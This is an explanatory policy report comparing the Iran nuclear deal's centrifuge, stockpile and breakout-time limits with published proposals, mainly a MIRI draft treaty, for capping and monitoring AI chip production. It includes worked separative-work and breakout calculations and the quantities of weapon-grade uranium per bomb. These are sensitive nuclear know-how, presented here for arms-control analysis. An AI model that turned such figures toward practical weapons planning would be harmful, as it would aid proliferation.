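# The 2015 Iran nuclear deal's enrichment limits as a model for capping AI chip production

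## What the Iran deal limited, and how chips are made

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, most of them on uranium enrichment, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. The limits were meant to ensure that, if Iran decided to break them, it would need about a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The agreement collapsed in stages from 2018, but it is still an unusually detailed example of governments limiting a country's capacity to make something dangerous while allowing civilian production to continue.

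A cap on the production of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, would raise similar problems. Someone would have to count the chipmaking machines, limit their output, track stocks and decide how much research to permit. How useful the Iran deal's provisions are as a model depends on the details of uranium enrichment and chipmaking.

### Enriching uranium

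Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope whose atoms split in a reactor and release energy, makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (U-238). Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent U-235, and nuclear weapons need at least 90 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for international inspectors, puts the border between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20 percent.

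The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary purification does not separate them. A centrifuge separates them by mass, which differs by a little over one percent. Operators feed the uranium, as uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6), into an upright cylinder that spins in a vacuum at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, while the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. Circulation along the cylinder carries slightly enriched gas to one end and slightly depleted gas to the other.

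A single centrifuge handles very little gas and enriches it only modestly. Engineers connect many machines side by side to form a stage, which handles more gas, then connect stages in a row to increase the enrichment. Each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. The whole arrangement is called a cascade. In Whitaker's example, machines of moderate quality need about ten stages to bring natural uranium to 3 percent. Adding stages, or passing the gas through the same ones again, gives a higher enrichment.

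Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. The number of SWU required depends on how much uranium a plant enriches, how far it enriches it, and how much U-235 it leaves in the waste. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent U-235, a plant that leaves 0.25 percent in the waste uses 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium, by the World Nuclear Association's figures. If it leaves 0.20 percent, it uses 8.9 SWU but only 9.4 kilograms. An operator short of centrifuges can therefore make up some of the shortage by using more natural uranium.

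Whitaker points out that for any one centrifuge design, a plant's capacity in SWU a year is proportional to the number of machines. Limiting the number of machines therefore limits capacity. But the number means little unless the design is fixed too, because European centrifuges alone range from 40 to 100 SWU a year.

Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. To reach 3.67 percent U-235, the ceiling in the Iran deal, a plant has to discard about 810 atoms of U-238. To go from there to 90 percent, it has to discard only about 183 more. (This simplified count ignores the U-235 that a real plant loses in its waste, and atoms discarded are not the same as SWU.) One tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapon-grade metal or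 gas. The World Nuclear Association says governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive because the last step is so small. The negotiators could not stop at counting centrifuges for the same reason, since a country with a large store of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work.

### The bargain of 2015

The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the agreement in full. Its main limits on enrichment, most of which ran for 10 or 15 years, were these:

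| Subject | Limit on Iran |
|---|---|
| Machines | 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest model (IR-1), in at most 30 cascades |
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 percent U-235 |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of UF6 at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms |
| Research | Tests with uranium on four newer models only (IR-4, IR-5, IR-6, IR-8), in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium; no prototype of a new design without approval |
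| Sites | Enrichment at Natanz only; no enrichment and no nuclear material at the underground Fordow plant |
| Purchases | Nuclear goods from abroad only through a monitored procurement channel |

Summaries of the deal often give a higher number of centrifuges. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016), for instance, gives a limit of 6,104. That figure includes the 1,044 centrifuges that Iran could keep at Fordow, which the agreement barred from enriching uranium. Two of the six cascades there were to make stable isotopes of other elements, and four were to stand idle. The agreement also blocked the plutonium route to a bomb, chiefly by requiring Iran to redesign its reactor at Arak. The plutonium limits are less useful for a comparison with chip factories.

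Iran had to complete a set of initial steps before it received sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, certified those steps, and relief began on 16 January 2016, which the parties called Implementation Day. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, and disposed of 98 percent of its roughly 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium.

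In exchange, the UN Security Council ended the sanctions in seven earlier resolutions. The EU again allowed bank transfers, insurance, shipping and imports of Iranian oil and gas. The United States stopped penalising foreign firms for much of the same business and agreed to license the sale of passenger aircraft. It kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, and it kept Iran out of the American banking system. Each side could reverse most of its concessions. The deal's text describes the measures on both sides as voluntary, and it records Iran's statement that it would treat any return of the nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own part.

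The IAEA was responsible for checking compliance. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, give them daily access to Natanz on request, and let them use electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously. Monitoring began early in the supply chain, with uranium ore concentrate and the tubes Iran used to make centrifuge rotors.

Political disputes went to a Joint Commission of the eight parties, which also approved exceptions. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days on access to a place Iran had not declared, the Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to carry it out, making 24 days in all. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together held five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision those five supported.

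### From wafer to AI chip

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin, polished disc sliced from a bar of very pure silicon. The factory, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists the steps as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. Machines lay down a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive resist. They print a pattern into the resist with light, then etch away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. Ionization adjusts how well parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The machines then repeat the cycle for the next layer.

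A lithography tool, or scanner, prints the pattern on the wafer. It works much like a slide projector in reverse, according to *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography industry. Light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image. The tool prints the image on one small patch of the wafer, then shifts the wafer and prints again until copies cover it. A finished chip can have up to 100 layers, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. ASML's *How microchips are made* explains that fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners for the critical layers with the smallest features and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for the rest. An advanced fab therefore needs both types of scanner.

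The usual measure of a fab's size is its wafer starts, the number of blank wafers it begins to process in a month. ASML says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months. If inspectors made a fab cut its wafer starts today, finished chips would keep arriving for weeks or months from wafers already in the line. A centrifuge cascade, by contrast, settles into steady production in about an hour, according to Whitaker.

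Some chips on every wafer fail, so a fab's output depends on its yield, the share of chips that work, as well as on the number of wafers it starts. A single speck of dust can ruin a chip. If a wafer has room for 100 chips and 70 of them work, the yield is 70 percent. A fab that raises its yield to 80 percent ships one-seventh more chips without installing a machine or starting an extra wafer. Yields on a new production line usually start low and improve with practice, so the same limit on wafers may allow more working chips in the third year than in the first.

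Chipmakers group their production methods into generations called process nodes, such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre". These names are labels and no longer describe the physical size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A newer node generally packs more transistors into the same area of silicon, so each wafer carries more computing power. Old nodes stay in use for years after a new one arrives. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, the new 2-nanometre process brought in 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes together brought in 71 percent.

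The last step is packaging, in which the manufacturer mounts the processor next to stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so that data moves quickly between processor and memory. The stacks come from separate memory fabs, and a shortage of either processors or stacks limits the number of finished AI chips.

### A few firms at each step

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories, or fabs. It hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China had 5.4 percent. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were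 running at full capacity, largely because of orders for AI servers.

Those shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of the advanced chips that matter here. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book that argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty on its website. According to the treaty's notes, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants support the 5-nanometre process used for most AI chips. The notes come from advocates of strict controls, who have a reason to conclude that the supply chain is easy to monitor, but the trade press describes the neighbouring steps similarly.

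ASML is the only producer of EUV scanners, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). Silicon Canals, a technology news site, says the same of production-ready machines, and adds that ASML's position depends on thousands of technologies from suppliers across Europe, the United States and Asia. This makes the machine hard to copy, but it also means that any of the supplier countries might want a say in a cap.

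The same three companies continue to make practically all high-bandwidth memory, though their market shares change quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives estimated revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 percent for SK hynix, down from 58 percent three months earlier, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for the American firm Micron (the shares sum to 101 percent because of rounding). The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race* reports that the bank UBS expects Samsung to lead in 2027 with 41 percent of shipments, against 39 percent for SK hynix and 20 percent for Micron.

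Commercial enrichment is just as concentrated. Four companies held 61.4 million of the world's 61.5 million SWU of annual capacity in 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association: Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC. Iran had only a small plant and sold nothing abroad, and the JCPOA did not limit the large producers. A cap on AI chips would restrict TSMC, whose position in its industry is closer to Rosatom's than to Iran's.

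### Matching the parts

The centrifuge corresponds to the lithography scanner in a fab. Each is a distinctive, countable machine that performs the step on which the rest of the plant depends. The match is loose because an enrichment plant consists largely of centrifuges and the pipes between them, whereas a fab needs many other kinds of tools, any of which can be the bottleneck.

Wafer capacity corresponds to separative work. Both measure how much a plant can produce regardless of what the product is for, whether that is fuel or bombs for an enrichment plant (measured in SWU a year) or phones or AI servers for a fab (measured in wafer starts a month). The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website accept that some of the same processes make smartphone chips, but argue that inspectors could, for now, easily distinguish finished AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM)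 and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

Enriched uranium corresponds to finished AI chips, since stocks of both build up if nobody limits them. Stored reactor-grade uranium is harmless until someone enriches it further, while an AI chip is ready to use as soon as its owner plugs it in. But uranium keeps almost indefinitely, while AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years.

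A new centrifuge model corresponds to a new process node. Both increase the output of each unit that inspectors count, so both can weaken a numerical cap without violating it. The remaining provisions also have counterparts in chipmaking. Having Natanz as the only enrichment site corresponds to having a list of designated fabs, keeping centrifuges under seal corresponds to mothballing scanners, and the procurement channel corresponds to requiring approval for purchases of fab equipment.

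The 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling has no obvious equivalent in chipmaking. Uranium becomes gradually more dangerous as it moves through a cascade, and inspectors can measure its enrichment level, but there is no similar scale for a half-finished wafer. The nearest substitute would be a limit on the performance or memory of the chips a fab may make. That would be a rule about product design, so it would need rewriting as designs change.

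The parties to the JCPOA did not offer it as a model. Paragraph xi of the preamble states that its provisions apply only between Iran and the other parties and "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". The same sentence protects states' rights under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the general principles of international law. The text gives no reason, but other countries that had or planned enrichment plants probably did not want to be held to Iran's terms in later negotiations. A government that objected to a cap on its fabs could reasonably cite the paragraph, since even in the nuclear field the deal applies only to its parties. The paragraph does not stop anyone from borrowing the deal's methods of counting, sealing and inspecting, but the case for using them on chips depends on whether they would work there.

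## Published proposals to limit AI chip production

Researchers have drafted rules for AI chip production, but in far less detail than the JCPOA's rules for centrifuges. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website shares much of that commentary.

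### The MIRI draft

The draft's main limit applies to training, the computation that produces a new AI model. Parties would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under inspection. To enforce this, inspectors would have to know where the AI chips are. Owners would therefore have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

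Article VI extends the monitoring back to the factories. A Coalition Technical Body, with a role like the IAEA's, would coordinate it. Inspectors would monitor the fabs that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each chip until its owner installed it in a declared facility. If they could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until acceptable monitoring was in place.

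Under the article's last paragraph, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but would stop a country from building up enough capacity to develop superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. Article XV already requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, so the cap would matter most if the country refused to comply.

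Scher and colleagues do not give a figure for the cap, a formula for calculating one or a method of dividing it among countries or firms. A cap would not apply automatically, because the Council acts by consensus and either the United States or China could prevent one by withholding agreement. The JCPOA's centrifuge limit, by contrast, was in the text, and Iran needed the other parties' agreement to depart from it.

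Even the stated aim of replacing old chips allows a wide range of production caps. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips that wear out at a steady rate. Replacing them takes 4 million new chips a year if each lasts five years, or 5 million if each lasts four. If every replacement is twice as fast as the chip it replaces, the world's computing power doubles while the number of chips stays the same. The draft defines a unit of computing speed that would avoid this last problem, the H100-equivalent, but it uses the unit to define clusters and does not apply it to the production cap.

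The annexes are also unwritten. They are meant to define AI chips and the plants that make them, and to specify how inspectors would monitor those plants. Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the missing definition of an AI chip is a harder problem for a production cap than for the rest of the draft. They acknowledge in their commentary that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they measure the total computing power of a cluster instead. A production cap cannot use that measure, because someone has to decide which chips count before they are assembled into a cluster.

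The commentary is not entirely consistent about how hard that decision would be. It describes AI chips in one place as easy to tell apart from other chips, but warns in another that a chip's function is difficult to judge from the outside. Both could be true if inspectors had access to chip designs and packaging lines, but an annex would have to grant that access, and chip designers would probably resist it.

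### What inspectors could check at a fab

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the MIRI draft's four authors, lists five measures for chip manufacturing and grades the readiness of each. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work before real use, and "low" that it lacks a working prototype or a full definition. The paper describes these grades as preliminary.

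| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new advanced fabs | High |
| Shut down fabs and confirm it with satellite images, electricity monitoring and similar means | High |
| Restrict access to chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Watch and inspect working fabs, for example to check that they make no more than a maximum number of chips | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain built-in controls on their use | Low |

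A shutdown of a fab is easier to verify than a limit on its production, according to these grades. This is plausible because a satellite can help to show that a large plant is idle, but someone checking a production limit has to know how many wafers the fab started, what was on them and how many of the chips worked. The JCPOA's negotiators faced the same difficulty with Natanz, which was allowed to keep enriching, and responded with daily access and continuous measurement.

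Most published proposals focus on tracking chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and only two would cap production: the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025).

The two proposals with a cap are not among the three that the comparison lists as including fab inspections. This is partly a matter of classification, since Article VI of the MIRI draft does provide for monitoring at production plants. Still, the researchers who have written most about inspecting fabs have generally not been designing a limit on output. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten identified as many as a hundred separate policies in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher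 and Lisa Thiergart. They classify it as including fab inspections, production tracking, a register of chip locations and export controls on AI chips, but not a production cap or export controls on fab equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider three measures technically sufficient today to keep new chips under control: following every chip from the fab to a monitored facility, refusing transfers outside the system, and halting any fab that inspectors cannot track. Their argument relies on the small number of firms at each step of production and on TSMC's dominance of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. They expect secret fabs to remain infeasible in the coming years. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

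Their judgement covers only technical feasibility. They did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, or model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those omissions matter a great deal for a cap, which would cost chipmakers sales and require them to open their most valuable plants to foreign inspectors.

### Tracking chips or capping output

Most of these proposals favour tracking AI chips over limiting their number, mainly because the chips are useful. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing AI models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and countries would have a reason to join because only members could own large clusters. Scher and colleagues consider a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if tracking chips and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but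 the world would lose the benefits of new AI chips, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making any.

The case for limiting production is strongest where a country breaks the agreement openly. Tracking can reveal that chips are missing, but it cannot stop a government from expelling inspectors and using the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. If the chips and factories remained, it might need very little time. They still doubt that the longer warning justifies dismantling the chips and factories, because they expect good verification and a credible threat of enforcement to deter most governments.

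The paper's own figures show that much of the danger lies in chips that already exist. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at half its peak speed, could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days. The limit was deliberately set low, and passing it is a long way from building superintelligence. But a country that left the agreement with several large data centres would have a substantial head start even if its fabs had produced almost nothing for a year. A cap on new chips therefore gives much less warning unless existing chips are also limited.

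Keeping track of the existing stock is difficult too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Neither capping production nor tracking new chips would locate those.

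Barnett and colleagues set out the most ambitious production limit, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. They argue that rival governments could check it independently because it requires only that the most advanced fabs stop producing. They suggest that one country might even impose it alone as a last resort. They cite forecasts from 2024 and 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. On those forecasts, an early moratorium would prevent most of that computing power from being built. At tenfold growth every two years, each year of delay would roughly triple the computing power in place when production stops.

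They also argue that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips or algorithm research. That is hard to reconcile with the later MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of a stock about 59,000 times as large today. This extrapolation is rough, because progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But even a much slower rate would erode a cap, which is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms, chip design and chip fabrication.

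Tracking chips is the better defence against secret diversion, while capping production gives more warning of an open breach, provided that the existing stock is small enough for new production to matter. The JCPOA used both methods. The MIRI draft outlines the same combination, but its monitoring provisions are far more developed than its cap.

Scher and colleagues suggest three other ways to get more warning. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. They could fit chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing a licence. They could also put key equipment in third countries, which could seize it if its owner left the agreement. All three would allow more production than a strict cap, but they would give foreign governments direct power over a country's computing. The draft does not require any of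 them.

### What the authors take from nuclear agreements

Scher and colleagues borrow from arms control throughout. They model the preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and take the idea of continuous monitoring at factories from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty let inspectors stationed outside former missile plants weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They cite the 150-kiloton ceiling on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, and the warship limits of 1922, as precedents for numerical limits.

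The most directly useful precedent in one published proposal is Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters, could not easily sign a chip treaty alongside China, and the proposal suggests a similar arrangement for its fabs.

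The MIRI draft mentions the JCPOA only once, as the reason the Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran. The mention comes in a discussion of enforcement, alongside the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. The draft uses the word "breakout" repeatedly but does not draw on the deal's one-year breakout target or its limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. Neither do Barnett and colleagues or Koopmanschap and Barten. This is surprising, because the JCPOA is a recent agreement that set numerical limits to address the problem the draft leaves open: how much production capacity a country can keep without being able to break out quickly.

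### Where governments stand

Researchers proposed the production caps described here, and none of these works cites a government that has proposed one. The closest official measures that Scher and colleagues cite are American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which restrict who can buy these products but don't limit how many are made worldwide.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but such talks are still several steps from a production limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, but they sketched a hypothetical six-stage route to it. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and limited information exchanges, then set up secure communication channels and confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. They would start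 negotiating on monitoring chip production only in the third stage.

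## The one-year breakout target and how it was calculated

The JCPOA's negotiators began by deciding how much warning they wanted, which the chip proposals have not done. In mid-2015 Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in two or three months, and the United States wanted to stretch that to at least a year. American officials thought a year would leave time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force, according to *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015). (Olli Heinonen is a former head of inspections at the IAEA.) Once a government has chosen a warning period and decided how much uranium makes a bomb, it can calculate how many centrifuges and how large a stockpile to allow.

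American officials stated the one-year target separately from the enrichment limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), which are given as numbers of centrifuges, percentages and kilograms. The news site Common Dreams (2015) reported in April that, according to a US statement on the talks, Iran had to limit its centrifuge research so that the breakout time stayed at a year or more for ten years. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) lists the main assumptions behind the figure: Iran would have only the permitted centrifuges and stockpile, and would not use the more powerful IR-2m machines it had put into storage.

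### How much uranium makes a bomb

The IAEA's standard unit for this is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of U-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment (25 divided by 0.9). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the figure allows for material lost in processing and is not a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

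A real bomb might need less. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, assumes 16 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in the finished core, as in a design that Iraq worked on in the 1980s. Iran would have to produce 20 kilograms to allow for a 20 percent loss in processing. The paper also cites experts who think that moderately skilled designers could manage with seven kilograms if they accepted a slightly smaller explosion than the one at Hiroshima.

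The significant quantity is a convention, but it is old and widely accepted, so Iran and its critics could argue about centrifuges without also arguing about how much uranium a bomb requires.

### The enrichment work for one bomb

To calculate the SWU needed, engineers assign each mixture of isotopes a value per kilogram, which depends only on the fraction of U-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

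The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to being pure U-235 or pure U-238. Separating isotopes therefore raises the total value, and the SWU are the increase. If a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste (usually called tails), then:

SWU = P·V(product) + W·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

The uranium has to balance, so F = P + W, and the U-235 has to balance in the same way. The calculation for Iran needs four values:

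| Material | U-235 | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Tails from natural uranium (assumed) | 0.3% | 5.771 |
| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 4.869 |
| Reactor-grade uranium at the JCPOA's ceiling | 3.67% | 3.028 |
| Weapon-grade uranium | 90% | 1.758 |

Suppose Iran breaks the agreement and uses its permitted stockpile first. The 300 kilograms of UF6 contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, because fluorine makes up nearly a third of the weight. If the plant enriches this to 90 percent and leaves waste at the concentration of natural uranium, each kilogram of product takes 30.18 kilograms of feed and leaves 29.18 kilograms of waste. The work per kilogram of product is 1.758 + (29.18 × 4.869) − (30.18 × 3.028), or about 52 SWU. Enriching the whole stockpile yields 6.7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and takes about 350 SWU.

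Iran then has to make the other 21.1 kilograms from natural uranium. With tails of 0.3 percent, each kilogram takes 218 kilograms of feed and about 193 SWU, so this part takes about 4,060 SWU. The total is about 4,400 SWU. (Stripping the reactor-grade uranium down to 0.3 percent as well would not change the total, because Iran would need correspondingly less natural uranium.)

Heinonen and Henderson report that the US government credited each IR-1 centrifuge with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. At 0.9, the 5,060 permitted machines would supply about 4,550 SWU a year, and Iran would have its 27.8 kilograms after 11.6 months.

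The stockpile limit matters as much to this result as the number of machines. With no reactor-grade uranium, Iran would need about 5,360 SWU, which would take its 5,060 machines about 14 months to supply. With as much as it could use, about 1,240 kilograms in the form of UF6 (four times the permitted stock), it would need only about 1,460 SWU, which the same machines could supply in under four months.

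A one-year breakout time allows about 5,950 IR-1 centrifuges if Iran holds no reactor-grade uranium, 4,900 if it holds 300 kilograms of UF6, and 1,620 if it holds 1,240 kilograms or more. Up to 1,240 kilograms, each extra 100 kilograms lowers the limit by about 350 centrifuges. Negotiators could use that figure to weigh a concession on the stockpile against one on centrifuges.

### How firm the year was

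The least certain input was the performance of the IR-1. Iran claimed 0.66 SWU a year, according to Heinonen and Henderson, although its own long-term plan, which the Institute for Science and International Security saw, credits each machine with roughly 1 SWU. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that IR-1s yielded a little under 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assume that he was counting kilograms of UF6 rather than of uranium, which would bring the figure down to about 1.3. Keeping everything else the same, the breakout times are:

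| SWU per IR-1 per year | Source of the figure | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran, during the talks | 15.9 months |
| 0.79 | Wisconsin Project, from production data | 13.3 months |
| 0.9 | United States, low estimate | 11.6 months |
| 1.0 | United States, high estimate; Iran's long-term plan | 10.5 months |
| 1.3 | Heinonen and Henderson's reading of the 2014 remark | 8.1 months |

Heinonen and Henderson put the breakout time at seven or eight months if the highest figure was right. They wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year, because a cap on the number of machines alone would allow more enrichment if the machines performed better than expected.

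Breakout time also depends on the choice of tails, because leaving more U-235 in the waste saves centrifuge time. If Iran accepted tails of 0.4 percent instead of 0.3, it would use 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 4.6, and the breakout time would fall from 11.6 months to 10.4. Iran would not have run short of feed. The deal set no limit on natural UF6, and Iran had 550 tons of it when the agreement took effect, according to Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

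However, the formula describes an ideal plant. It ignores gas lost in the pipes and the time needed to reconnect cascades designed for reactor fuel. The Wisconsin Project notes that a newly started cascade must also run for a while before operators can withdraw any product. These delays might have cancelled out the gain from higher tails, but nobody could be sure, since Iran had never made weapon-grade uranium.

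The Wisconsin Project also arrived at 12 months for 5,060 centrifuges, but it assumed a smaller bomb, which shortens the time, and weaker centrifuges, which lengthen it. It also assumed that Iran would start from natural uranium alone. If Iran had first used the permitted 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, the same assumptions would give less than nine months. The two one-year estimates therefore support each other less than they seem to. The Wisconsin Project's estimate falls to 2.9 months if the supply of low-enriched uranium is unlimited.

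The estimate from before the deal is easier to reproduce. In 2015 Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s at Natanz and had over 8,000 kilograms of low-enriched UF6, far more than one bomb required. At 0.9 SWU a year each, those machines could have done the 1,460 SWU in 2.2 months, which is within the official estimate of two to three months. The Wisconsin Project calculated 1.6 months, mainly because it assumed a smaller bomb.

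The amount of uranium needed for a bomb could affect the breakout estimate more than any other input. If Iran could have built a weapon with seven kilograms of uranium in its core, and lost 20 percent in processing, the 5,060 centrifuges and the permitted stockpile would have yielded enough for one weapon in about two months.

The one-year estimate also depended on Iran leaving its stored centrifuges in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran would probably reinstall its IR-2m centrifuges if it broke out, which would cut the time to seven months. It expected the breakout time to fall to four months by year 13, as the limits loosened. Together, these estimates suggest that the deal made the breakout time several times longer, increasing it to between seven months and a little over a year for a standard significant quantity.

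### What breakout time leaves out

The breakout period ends when Iran has enough weapon-grade uranium, as UF6 gas, for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, which defends the deal, points out that Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. It estimates that these steps would take several months or longer. It also argues that no government is likely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested bomb. On the figures above, the permitted centrifuges would have needed another 14 months to enrich the uranium for each further bomb, so a small arsenal would have taken years.

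Those omissions make the deal look weaker than it was, but two others make it look stronger. One is that Iran might not have used Natanz at all. According to the Arms Control Association, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely enrich uranium for a bomb at a secret plant. Iran had already built one, at Fordow, before foreign intelligence services found it. The limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz could not stop Iran from running machines elsewhere. To detect those, the deal relied on inspectors tracking uranium ore and centrifuge parts, and on access to suspicious sites.

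The response also cannot begin on the first day. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to reach a technical judgement, and political leaders would have to accept it and then persuade other governments. If that took four months, fewer than eight of the 11.6 months would remain.

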